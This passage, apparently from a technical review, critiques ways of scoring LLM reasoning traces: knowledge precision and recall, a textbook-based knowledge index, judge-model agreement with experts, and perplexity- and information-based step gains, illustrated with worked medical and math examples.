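A grader model then reads a trace and labels every fact on the list as applied correctly, applied incorrectly or not applied. Let $R$ be the set of facts on the list, $A$ the facts that the trace applies, and $C$ the facts that it applies correctly. Knowledge precision (KP), knowledge recall (KR) and their harmonic mean, F1, are

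$$\text{KP} = \frac{|C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{KR} = \frac{|C|}{|R|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{KP} \cdot \text{KR}}{\text{KP} + \text{KR}}$$

Suppose the list for the bladder cancer question had four facts: platinum drugs are a standard treatment for bladder cancer, they can damage the inner ear, they cross-link DNA, and cross-links stop a cell from copying its DNA. (This list is made up because the question isn't from MMLU.) The sound trace applies the facts about the ear and about cross-linking, both correctly. Its precision is 2/2, its recall is 2/4, and its F1 is 2/3.

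The lucky trace gets the same scores. It also applies those two facts correctly, and the grader doesn't penalize its false comparison of carboplatin with cisplatin because that comparison isn't on the list. This is a serious gap, because Hwang and colleagues describe precision as an indicator of hallucinated knowledge, but with this grading procedure it can only register errors about facts on the list. The KI examines every step, so it can catch a false claim that nobody anticipated, but it can't detect a missing fact. Knowledge recall can, if the fact is on the list.

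### Right answers, wrong answers and the facts behind them

Hwang and colleagues scored thirteen models. Six of them are in this table, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | KP, right answers | KP, wrong answers | KR, right answers | KR, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 64.6 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 70.6 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 82.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0 | 98.2 | 60.9 | 75.8 | 49.1 |
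| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.9 | 99.0 | 75.2 | 82.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.1 | 99.5 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88.4 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 84.4 |

Knowledge precision was between 98.1% and 99.5% for all thirteen models in traces that reached the right answer. Traces that reach it by luck may still rely on false facts more often than these figures imply, because false claims outside the list don't count. The grader also sees the correct answer, which may make it more lenient toward traces that reach it.

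For most models, over 80% of the facts applied in reaching a wrong answer were still correct. So a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has its facts wrong in general. The model may have made one bad mistake, left something out, or drawn the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

One pair of responses shows how far facts and answers can come apart. The question is what a common nuclear fission reactor does, and the options include "heats water" and "generates electricity directly". The list has seven facts, one of which is that reactors don't generate electricity directly. Llama3.1-8B applied all seven correctly, according to the grader, for a precision and recall of 100%. It then chose "generates electricity directly", as the option "closest to the truth". R1-Distill-Llama-8B applied only three of the seven and answered correctly. (It's debatable whether Llama3.1-8B really applied the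 fact about electricity, given its answer, so this may partly be a grading error.)

Low recall is therefore not always a fault. Two facts are often enough to answer a question with four options, so a model doesn't need to state the rest. Overall, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had lower recall than Llama3.1-8B (78.6% against 89.7%) but higher accuracy.

The R1 models, which are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, write out their thinking before giving a short explanation. Hwang and colleagues scored only the explanation because the thinking was long and repetitive. The scores for these models therefore apply only to a summary of the reasoning and would miss false starts in the thinking.

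To test whether missing facts cause wrong answers, the researchers took questions that Llama3-8B had got wrong and put facts from the list into the prompt. Among questions where it had misapplied at least one fact, accuracy reached 66.2% when the prompt included both the misapplied facts and the ones it had left out. But part of the improvement comes from hints, because the models that wrote the lists had been given the answers, and some facts nearly give the answer away. For example, the reactor list includes the statement that reactors must heat water to produce steam, and the correct option is "heats water".

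### Using the fact scores in training

Hwang and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one response in a pair over the other. They generated 32 responses to each question. For the baseline, they preferred responses with a correct answer. For the other versions, they chose a correct response with the highest precision, weighting each fact by how often the four models had listed it. They broke ties at random, in favor of high recall, or in favor of low recall, depending on the version.

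| Responses favored in training | KP | KR | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.9 | 82.0 | 66.3 | 238.4 |
| Correct answer only | 94.4 | 85.9 | 70.3 | 271.1 |
| High precision, random recall | 96.2 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 313.4 |
| High precision, high recall | 96.5 | 92.6 | 70.1 | 378.0 |
| High precision, low recall | 94.8 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 198.6 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from preferring correct answers. Selecting for facts as well added at most half a percentage point, or about 14 of the 2,827 test questions, which could easily be due to chance. The rise in precision is less impressive than it looks because training selected for the same measure used in the test.

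Favoring low recall (last row) cut the length of responses by about a quarter compared with the baseline, without reducing accuracy. Choosing the shortest correct responses instead cut accuracy to 62.7%. Recall on the list seems to separate the facts a response needs from the ones it doesn't need better than token count does.

### When language models write the reference facts

A list of facts from language models is a weaker standard than a textbook. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o look up about 4,000 of their facts on the web, and it accepted 94.1%. They then checked 100 of the 232 rejected facts by hand and found that only 33 were false. In another 25 cases GPT-4o had been too strict, 23 were ambiguous, and 13 were true but GPT-4o lacked the information to confirm them. By this estimate, about 2% of the list is false.

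That estimate is probably too low. The team reviewed only facts that GPT-4o had rejected, so any false fact it accepted still counts as true. GPT-4o was also one of the four models that generated the list, and it may well accept its own mistakes.

The example that the paper prints for college mathematics contains such a mistake. Water drips from an upside-down cone, 2 cm tall with a radius of 1 cm at the top, and the question is how fast the water level falls. One fact on the list is that the derivative of the volume with respect to height is $(\pi/3)r^2$, where $r$ is the radius of the water's surface. But $r$ shrinks as the water falls. Since $r = h/2$, the volume is $\pi h^3/12$ and the derivative is

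$$\frac{dV}{dh} = \frac{\pi h^2}{4} = \pi r^2$$

which is three times the value on the list. A model that used the listed formula would get a wrong answer, and a grader that trusted the list could mark the correct derivative as a misapplied fact.

The grader is a small Llama model trained to imitate GPT-4o's labels. It matches those labels closely, with F1 scores of about 95 out of 100 for judging whether a trace applies a fact and 96 for judging whether it does so correctly. But Hwang and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4o's labels agree with people's.

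### Sources that lack the fact, are out of date or disagree

Textbooks avoid the problem of language model errors, but they have gaps. The REVEAL study found that many steps a source doesn't support are still true. The KI has only two verdicts, consistent and inconsistent, and both are misleading for a step the textbooks don't cover.

Giordano and Razniewski use a judge that labels a statement as entailed by the passages, contradicted by them, or neutral, which covers both missing evidence and conflicting passages. They also tested the checker on statements known to be true or false. The judge accepted 91.5% of facts taken from Wikipedia articles in the reference collection, but only 2.2% of statements in which they had swapped in the wrong object, such as someone else's birthplace. Their checker therefore rarely accepts a false statement but fails to accept about one true statement in twelve,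 even when the collection contains the evidence. Anyone could easily run the same two tests on the KI with sentences from the textbooks.

Adding more documents has limited benefit. By one model's estimate, the 20 documents that BeQu uses per subject contain 55% of the information in a set of 50 and 41% of the information in a set of 200. Any set will miss some information, and a rare fact may not be in any of the documents.

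Outdated sources are a particular problem in medicine. If doctors change the standard treatment for a disease, older textbooks will still list the previous one, so a model that gives the outdated answer would get a higher KI than a model that has learned the new treatment. The risk is smaller for exam questions, which mostly test settled material, than for questions from current practice.

Two sources can also disagree without either being wrong. Rose and colleagues give a rate of about 49% for hearing loss after cisplatin, and the carboplatin label gives 33%. The figures come from different patients, and a careful expert would accept either with the right qualification. But a step that puts the risk at "about half" matches only the first source, so its score depends on which source the search returns.

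Some recent medical systems have their judge label the evidence before using it. The judge prompt in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) lists five labels for a retrieved passage: useful, irrelevant, insufficient, conflicting or generic. The "generic" label would suit the passage that lists hearing loss as a side effect of carboplatin but doesn't compare the two drugs. A version of the KI could use these labels to decide which steps to score and report the rest as unchecked.

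### How often judge models agree with experts

Even with a perfect source, a language model still has to judge whether the step agrees with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that use judge models in medicine. Only 13 reported a rate of agreement with experts that could be compared across studies. These rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

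Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most of the statements are true. If 95% of steps are true, a judge that accepts everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

and the judge that accepts everything gets $\kappa = 0$. In one study in the review, a raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. Across the ten studies that reported kappa, the median was 0.78.

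Checking a specific claim against a specific text seems to be one of the easier tasks for a judge. Li and colleagues cite a study of hospital summaries in which a judge agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 propositions. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a DeepSeek model decided whether 70 quotations supported the clinical claims attached to them. The model agreed with one person on 91.4% of pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the two people agreed on 91.4%. Whenever the model disagreed with a person, the model was stricter. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement between a GPT-5.4-mini judge and trained annotators on 3,864 narrow grading items, though all the responses came from one model. These judges are newer than GPT-4o, and a KI computed today could use one of them.

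Model judges agree less with people when the error is subtler. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge and a physician looked for several kinds of mistake in 500 medical responses. Their kappa was 0.76 for errors stated with confidence and 0.75 for made-up entities, but 0.42 for real medical terms that the response misapplied. Similarly, in one study in the review by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. The false step in the lucky trace is a subtle error of this type, because both drugs exist and both damage hearing, and only the comparison is backwards.

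Some of the disagreement is between the experts themselves, so a figure for a judge's accuracy means little unless the reader knows whose opinion it was compared with. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers by language models as correct or incorrect. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61, and comparing each physician with the consensus of the other nine gave 0.71. Against the physicians' consensus, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.69, and the weakest, a small Gemma model, scored 0.33. Li and colleagues describe one judge whose agreement was 0.83 when matching any one expert was enough, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

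The physicians also declined to judge more often when the answers were harder, passing on a median of 2.7% of the easiest answers and 13.7% of the hardest. Seven of the nine judge models declined at most about 0.5% of the time overall, and two of the best never did. A model judging facts for the KI will therefore usually give a verdict even when the textbooks don't justify one.

Philipp and colleagues also found a bias toward a model's own work. Four of five models accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. Wu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they used GPT-4o to judge Qwen models. But GPT-4o also restates each step before checking it, so it judges some of its own wording.

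Using several judges doesn't reliably help. The best group of five in the German study did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which tested whether models admit uncertainty, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and pooling their votes didn't improve on the best single judge. Requiring all four to agree did roughly halve the number of responses wrongly let through, compared with using GPT-5.5 alone. Some studies in the review by Li and colleagues got better results with groups of judges, so the benefit may depend on the task.

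Based on this literature, *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on patient cases, recommends comparing the judge with physicians separately for each criterion, because good agreement on factual completeness may not carry over to safety or the choice of treatment. By that rule, the high figures for matching claims to quotations support only the last stage of the KI, not the query or the search, where a mistake can give the judge the wrong passage.

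A simple model shows what imperfect judging does to a comparison. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's steps is true, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the true steps and a share $b$ of the false ones. The expected KI is

$$E[\text{KI}] = ap + b(1-p)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true steps ($a = 0.95$) and 30% of false ones ($b = 0.3$). A model with 90% true steps then scores 0.885 on average, and one with 80% scores 0.82. The ranking is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. This assumes that the judge's acceptance rates are the same for both models. If the weaker model's errors are subtler and the judge accepts 60% of them, its score rises to 0.88 and the gap falls to half a point. Training a model to imitate expert explanations could plausibly make its errors subtler in this way, because it teaches the model to sound like an expert even where it is wrong.

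## Measuring whether a step brings the answer closer

Every step in the sound trace for the bladder cancer question agrees with the textbooks, including the useless remark that cisplatin enters the body through a vein. A grader needs a measure of progress to distinguish that remark from the step about cross-linking DNA. The usual method is to show the trace to a language model one step at a time and record the probability it gives to the correct answer after each step. A step that raises this probability has brought the answer closer, at least for that model.

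The method needs an answer key but no expert grades for the individual steps, which makes it cheap. (ReCEval uses a similar calculation but measures the gain toward the answer that the model actually gave, right or wrong.)

### From probability to perplexity

Let $Q$ be the question, $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ the steps, and $A^*$ the correct answer, which consists of $N$ tokens. The scorer model, which supplies the probabilities, reads the question and the first $i$ steps. It then gives the correct answer the probability

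$$P_i = \prod_{j=1}^{N} P(A^*_j \mid Q, s_{1:i}, A^*_{<j})$$

where $A^*_{<j}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before the $j$-th.

Long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones because there are more factors to multiply. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the geometric mean per token and inverting it:

$$\text{PPL}_i = P_i^{-1/N}$$

For a one-token answer, perplexity is the inverse of the probability. If the scorer gives the letter D a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice among four options. A probability of 100% gives the minimum perplexity, 1. There is no maximum, and a probability of 1% gives a perplexity of 100.

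The form of the answer strongly affects its perplexity. If the answer key contains the letter D and the scorer gives it a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16. If the key instead contains a four-token phrase, and the scorer gives the first token a probability of 1/16 and each of the other three a probability of 1, the perplexity is $16^{1/4} = 2$, although the whole answer still has a probability of 1/16. Wording may also affect the perplexity. If the key contains "cross-linking of DNA" but the scorer gives "DNA cross-linking" a higher probability, a step that happens to use the key's phrase will lower the perplexity without adding any pharmacological information.

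### InfoGain and its scorer

In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, the gain from a step is the fall in perplexity it causes, and InfoGain is the average over all the steps:

$$\Delta\text{PPL}_i = \text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i \qquad \Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \Delta\text{PPL}_i$$

Here $\text{PPL}_0$ is the perplexity after the question alone. With made-up probabilities for the letter D, the sound trace might look like this:

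| After reading | Probability of D | Perplexity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 25% | 4 | |
| Cisplatin damages hearing more often than carboplatin | 40% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| So he probably received cisplatin | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cisplatin enters the body through a vein | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Cisplatin cross-links DNA | 80% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The InfoGain is 2.75/4, or about 0.69. The measure does what it should with the step about the vein, which gets nothing.

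Wu and colleagues compute every perplexity with the same scorer, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B without the extra training that the tested models received. They use a separate model because language models tend to score their own writing more favorably. A shared scorer also puts all the traces on one scale. If each model scored its own traces, a model that had memorized the answer would start with a perplexity near 1 and show almost no gain, however good its reasoning was.

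The drawback is that InfoGain measures how much a trace helps Qwen2.5-7B, which may differ from how much it helped the model that wrote it. Some evidence suggests that useful steps carry over between models. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's trace on competition mathematics. As little as 20% of the trace let the weaker models solve problems they had failed before. This worked even across model families, with Qwen3-0.6B continuing traces by GPT-OSS-20B.

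But the difficulty of a step also varies between models. Bachmann and colleagues measure a trace's "potential", the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from a given point. They estimate it by sampling 128 continuations. In one problem, a woman walks 9 kilometers at two different speeds and stops for coffee each time, and the model must find her speed and the length of the stop. Setting up the equations and solving for the speed barely raised the potential of a small Qwen2.5 model. The potential rose much more when the model put the speed back into an equation to get the time, which most people would find easier. If a different model had been used for scoring, different steps would probably have received credit.

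### What the average loses

When the gains are added up, every perplexity except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta I = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

A trace with perplexities of 8, 5, 5 and 2 has three steps, with gains of 3, 0 and 3. The average gain is 2, and the short formula, (8 − 2)/3, gives the same result. Traces with perplexities of 8, 2, 2 and 2 or 8, 30, 30 and 2 also average 2. Because the average depends only on the first perplexity, the last perplexity and the number of steps, only the individual gains show which steps helped.

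If the model adds three empty steps to the first trace, InfoGain falls from 2 to 1. That may be reasonable for a measure of efficiency, and Wu and colleagues do describe a low value as a sign of redundant or uninformative steps. But InfoGain would also fall if the model explained its reasoning more carefully, or if GPT-4o divided the same text more finely, so a low value can't distinguish bad reasoning from good reasoning spread over many steps.

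A trace that simply states the correct answer in one step, with no reasoning, gets the highest score. That step could lower the perplexity from 8 to nearly 1, for an InfoGain of almost 7.

### A scale that favors unlikely answers

A fall in perplexity from 20 to 10 counts ten times as much as a fall from 2 to 1. For a one-token answer, both double the probability, and a logarithmic scale treats them alike:

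| Perplexity | Probability | Gain in perplexity | Gain in bits | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 10 | 5% to 10% | 10 | 1 | 5 points |
| 2 to 1 | 50% to 100% | 1 | 1 | 50 points |

The same thing happens in the bladder cancer example. The step comparing the two drugs and the step about cross-linking each multiply the probability of D by 1.6, but the earlier step gets twice the credit because it starts from a higher perplexity.

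Logarithms are the standard choice in information theory, partly because gains from independent pieces of evidence then add up. Plain probability is also defensible, since going from 50% to certainty settles the question, while going from 5% to 10% leaves the scorer almost as likely to be wrong. Raw perplexity is hard to justify because it gives the most weight to changes among answers to which the scorer still assigns a low probability. The introduction to *Knowledge or Reasoning?* describes InfoGain as a "probability gap" between steps, but the formula uses perplexity, and the two would rank the rows of the table in opposite orders.

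The effect is large in the published results. After SFT, the Qwen model has an InfoGain of 9.291 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, but only 0.157 on MedQA. Both are multiple-choice medical exams, and the model's reasoning is surely not 59 times better on one than on the other. A random choice among four letters has a perplexity of 4, which can fall by at most 3, to 1. An average fall of more than 9 per step therefore means either that the scorer initially gave some correct answers very low probability, or that much of the perplexity came from the wording of the answer key.

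The SFT model averages 2.347 across the five medical tests, and MedMCQA contributes almost 80% of that, so a large relative change on MedQA would barely change the average.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about audio. It passes each gain through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that one extreme case can't dominate. A gain of 10 then scores 0.99995 and a gain of 1 scores 0.73. But a part of the reasoning that contributes nothing still scores 0.5, whereas leaving it out scores 0, so the scoring rewards padding.

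### The comparison with similarity scores

Before InfoGain, a common way to score a step without expert labels was to measure its similarity to the question. ROSCOE, a set of such measures from 2022, turns text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and compares them. Wu and colleagues object that a good step often brings in knowledge that the question doesn't mention, so similarity to the question doesn't show that the step is true or helpful.

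Wu and colleagues ran two ROSCOE measures on traces from an untrained Qwen model, a version after SFT and a version after RL. Averaged over four medical tests, "faithfulness" was 0.781 for all three models, and "informativeness" was 0.781, 0.781 and 0.782. KI and InfoGain did differ between the models, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the older measures are unreliable.

The near-identical scores are a good reason not to use ROSCOE for this comparison. All three models write about the patient in the question, so their traces resemble the question to about the same degree. Faithfulness varies more between tests than between models. It is about 0.74 on MedMCQA and 0.84 on PubMedQA, where each question includes a research abstract and so offers much more text to resemble. Similarity would also barely distinguish the sound trace from the lucky one, because they differ mainly in the names of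 two related drugs.

InfoGain separates the models, but that doesn't show that it measures reasoning. If training changed how many steps the models write, the number of steps would separate them too, and InfoGain depends directly on that number. To show that it does measure reasoning, someone would have to compare its scores with human judgments of the same steps.

### Information gain as a test for errors

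An earlier measure avoids some of these problems. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use logarithms and keep the steps separate. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $X_j$ everything in the trace up to step $j$, including the question. Their information gain is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_{j-1}) = E[\log p(Y \mid X_j)] - E[\log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})]$$

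This is how much step $j$ reduces uncertainty about the correct answer beyond what the earlier text already does, averaged over many questions. The average is never negative, but the corresponding difference of log probabilities can be negative for a single trace. Ton and colleagues use that difference to look for the step where a particular solution goes wrong.

Their main theorem concerns models that lack a skill. They treat any task as a sequence of basic operations. To find $z = 2(u + v)$, for example, a model has to add and then multiply. They call an operation unidentifiable if the training data contained nothing from which the model could learn or assemble it. By the theorem, once a solution requires an unidentifiable operation, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer. The gain should drop to zero at that step and stay there, which would show where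 the model failed.

This depends on two assumptions. First, the model can only carry out operations it could have learned, whatever the prompt asks for. Second, once the model leaves the correct path, what it writes is statistically independent of what it should have written, given the last point the two paths share.

The assumption about leaving the correct path is doubtful. In an example from the paper, Llama-3-8B has to calculate $3x + 2y$ for $x = 51{,}290$ and $y = 90{,}718$. It gets $3x$ wrong by 100 and ends with 335,206 instead of 335,306. Five of the six digits are right, so a reader who can't do the sum would learn a great deal about the correct answer from the wrong one. The lucky trace also breaks the assumption, because its false claim about carboplatin still points to D.

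A deeper problem with applying mutual information to mathematics is that the question already determines the answer, as the values of $x$ and $y$ determine $3x + 2y$. An ideal reasoner would therefore have no uncertainty about the answer after reading the question, and every step, right or wrong, would have a gain of zero. The measured gain is positive only because real models can't do all the work at once, so it always depends on the limits of the model used to measure it.

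Ton and colleagues fine-tune a "supervisor" model to predict the final answer from a partial reasoning trace. To make the training data, they cut each trace off after every step and attach the correct answer. The supervisor should give better estimates than a model not trained for this task, which may be unable to predict an answer from a partial solution. But it needs new training for each setting, and they list the computation required as a limitation.

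### Four experiments and their false alarms

The experiments compare information gain with two methods that rely on whether final answers are correct. An outcome reward model is a classifier that reads a partial trace and predicts whether the language model will get the answer right. Math-Shepherd has a model complete the solution several times from each step and counts the correct results. Each method flags a step as wrong if the step's score falls below a threshold.

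In the simplest experiment, a program rather than a real language model produces the solutions by applying five operations to a list of five numbers. In each version, one operation sometimes fails. In the hardest version, the third operation fails exactly when the second produces a number above 150. The outcome reward model learns to detect the large number and marks the second step as wrong, although that step is correct. Math-Shepherd can't locate the error because every completion fails from the start.

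In the arithmetic experiment, Llama-3-8B calculated $3x$, $2y$ and $3x + 2y$ for random numbers below 100,000. It got 80% of the first results right, 98% of the second and 42% of the third. The information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, dropping close to zero at the addition, where the model mostly failed. The outcome reward model averaged 0.24 at all three steps, apparently because it could predict from $x$ and $y$ alone whether the model would fail. Most errors involved one large and one small number.

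For more natural text, Ton and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They had GPT-4 rewrite solutions so that every multiplication was wrong. They then kept only wrong solutions that also contained a subtraction and correct solutions with neither operation, so that subtraction would be correlated with wrong answers without causing them. Multiplication had an information gain of 0.026, while the other three operations had gains of about 1. The outcome reward model gave low scores to both multiplication (0.024) and subtraction (0.013).

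The last experiment used the human-graded solutions in PRM800K. Steps that people marked correct had an average gain of 0.168, compared with 0.058 for wrong steps and −0.011 for neutral ones.

The results for individual steps are less clear than these averages:

| Experiment | Wrong steps caught by information gain | Correct steps it flags | Correct steps the outcome reward model flags | Correct steps Math-Shepherd flags |
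|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, hardest version | 98% | 6% | 54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 51% | 2% | 7% | 86% |
| GSM8K, altered | 95% | 62% | 100% | – |
| PRM800K | 84% | 37% | 18% | – |

Information gain had the best overall accuracy in all four tests. But in PRM800K, the most realistic one, it flagged more than a third of the correct steps, twice as many as the outcome reward model did. Its accuracy was 74% on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, where guessing would give 50%. In the arithmetic test, it missed about half of the errors, possibly in part because of near misses such as 335,206.

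The GSM8K result also fits the theorem less well than it seems to. In all three altered solutions that the paper prints, the subtraction comes after a faulty multiplication. One of them begins with 12 × 2 = 46 and later subtracts 58 from 120. The theorem predicts no gain from any step after the error, but subtraction has a measured gain of 1.06. The method correctly does not flag subtraction, although its own theory predicts that it would. The 62% of correct steps that it does flag are closer to what one would expect from the theorem.

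In PRM800K, wrong steps raised the probability of the right answer more than neutral steps did, so a positive gain does not prove that a step is correct.

### When a false step helps

Ton and colleagues expect a wrong step to add nothing even when the final answer is right. They consider the problem minor because only 1.2% of their arithmetic samples combined a wrong step with a correct answer. But the combination can be common on harder questions, as it is among the olympiad problems in ProcessBench.

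Wu and colleagues accept that false steps can have a high gain, which is one reason they report the KI alongside InfoGain. In the lucky trace, the KI would mark the comparison of the two drugs as false even if the scorer treated carboplatin exactly like cisplatin and gave the two traces similar gains.

The two scores fail when the error is in an inference. Suppose a model writes that cisplatin treats bladder cancer and damages hearing, and that it must therefore cross-link DNA. Each fact is true, and the step brings D closer, so both scores are high. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a drug could do both things through another mechanism.

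### When the last step just states the answer

Most traces end with a step like "so the answer is D". Almost any scorer will give D a high probability once that step is included. If the earlier steps barely raised that probability, the last step gets nearly all the gain, although it contains no reasoning.

The final perplexity is close to 1 if the last step states the right answer, and probably high if it states a wrong one. InfoGain, as an average over steps, then depends mostly on whether the final answer was correct and how many steps there were, so it adds little to the final-answer accuracy it was meant to go beyond. The effect on the published scores depends on how often the scored steps include the final answer. A grader could avoid this problem by first removing any step that states the answer.

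The timing of the gain is still useful. Bachmann and colleagues found that when the potential stays near zero and then jumps at the very end, the model has almost always guessed. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B gave the correct answer, 80, after a long trace that didn't lead to it, and wrote as much. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, late jumps occurred in 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% from Qwen2.5-7B and none from Qwen3-32B. InfoGain wouldn't show this, because its average is the same whether the perplexity falls early or late.

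### When the scorer already knows the answer

InfoGain cannot exceed $(\text{PPL}_0 - 1)/t$, so an easy question gets a low score whatever the model writes. For example, if the scorer gives the correct answer a probability of 95% before reading any steps, its perplexity is about 1.05, and even a perfect trace can lower that by only about 0.05.

The problem gets worse as models improve. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of a correct answer changes over a trace by sampling 50 continuations from each step. With its "thinking" mode on, which makes it write much longer traces, Qwen3-1.7B had a better than 50% chance of success from before the first step through the last in 61% of responses. With the mode off, the figure was 24%. Model size also mattered. Without thinking, the figure rose from 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model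 to 39% for the 8-billion one. Most of the improvement came from problems that the models could effectively solve at the outset, which left little for the steps to add.

Those figures are for models continuing their own traces, but a strong scorer has the same limitation. A weaker scorer would leave more room for gain, though a good step might not improve its prediction of the answer. One solution is to leave out questions where the starting perplexity is close to 1, much as Bachmann and colleagues leave out questions that a model always answers correctly.

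### When a necessary step makes the answer less likely

For the bladder cancer question, a careful doctor might first note that cisplatin produces free radicals, which damage the inner ear. This is true and relevant, but it makes option C look better. The doctor then notes that the question asks about the beneficial effect, which rules C out. If the first step lowers the probability of D from 50% to 10% and the second raises it to 80%, the perplexity goes from 2 to 10 to 1.25, so the steps have gains of −8 and 8.75. A grader who deleted every step with a negative gain would remove the explanation of why C is tempting but wrong.

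Sometimes a model tries something unproductive, returns to where it was and continues. Ton and colleagues argue that such a detour should score a zero or negative gain. But the measure doesn't distinguish unproductive detours from necessary ones, since both lower the probability of the correct answer at first.

Detours are common even in correct traces. In the AIME study, the potential rose more or less steadily in 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model. It dropped sharply in 5% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 41% of those from Qwen3-0.6B. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential must rise on average across all correct traces, but it can still go up and down a great deal within a single trace.

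Some necessary steps show a gain under one method but not under another. One example is a long multiplication that a model always gets right. If the scorer has to answer immediately, as with InfoGain, seeing the product helps, so the step shows a gain. If the model can continue the solution instead, it can redo the multiplication, so already having the product doesn't change its chance of success and the potential stays flat.

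Du and colleagues tested whether a judge model can pick out the steps that matter by reading a trace. The judges did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. One trace shows why the task is hard. The model twice wonders, in nearly the same words, whether it has made a mistake. One of these steps had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, while the other, which led it to a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

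### More certain or more correct

Calculating any of these gains requires the correct answer. When there is no answer key, some papers use the model's own certainty instead. *STEP* (2026) tracks how the probability a model gives to its own final answer changes over the trace. *InfoDensity* (2026) treats a fall in entropy between steps as a sign of quality. Entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are, and is zero when the model is certain.

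Certainty and correctness can come apart completely. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, give a simple example. A question has two possible answers, and the model starts at 50% for each. It then writes one of two steps with equal chance. One raises the probability of the correct answer to 90%, and the other lowers it to 10%. Either way the model becomes more certain, and its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. But the probability of the correct answer has changed by a factor of either 1.8 or 0.2, so the average change in its logarithm is

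$$\frac{\ln 1.8 + \ln 0.2}{2} \approx -0.51$$

By this measure, the model has moved away from the truth.

The assumption in the title rules out such cases. It requires that, among steps that make the model more certain, the log probability of the correct answer rises on average. The paper argues that there is no particular reason to expect this of a model trained only to predict ordinary text, but that there is for a model trained on correct solutions.

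To test this, Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's entropy over answers and the surprisal of the correct answer along each reasoning trace, for sixteen models. A value near 1 means the model gives the correct answer more probability as it becomes more certain. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH is a set of competition math problems.

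| Model | Training | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Text prediction only | −0.53 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | With SFT | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text prediction only | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With SFT | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Text prediction only | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | With SFT | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | SFT and RL | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

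Further training made a large difference for Gemma and Llama. In a separate experiment, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from negative to positive as the researchers fine-tuned it on worked GSM8K solutions, which supports the claim that the training was the cause. Shuffling the tokens of a trace brought the correlation close to zero in the four models they tried, so the effect depends on the trace's content and not just its length.

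The correlations are weaker on MATH, where many of the smaller models can't solve the problems. The paper interprets this as a sign that certainty stops tracking correctness when a task exceeds a model's ability. That is plausible, but the −0.77 correlation for the DeepSeek model may have another cause. The experiment cut off every response at 600 tokens, and models of this type often write thousands. A response without a readable answer counted as a "null" answer, so a model that repeatedly reached the limit would have looked certain and wrong.

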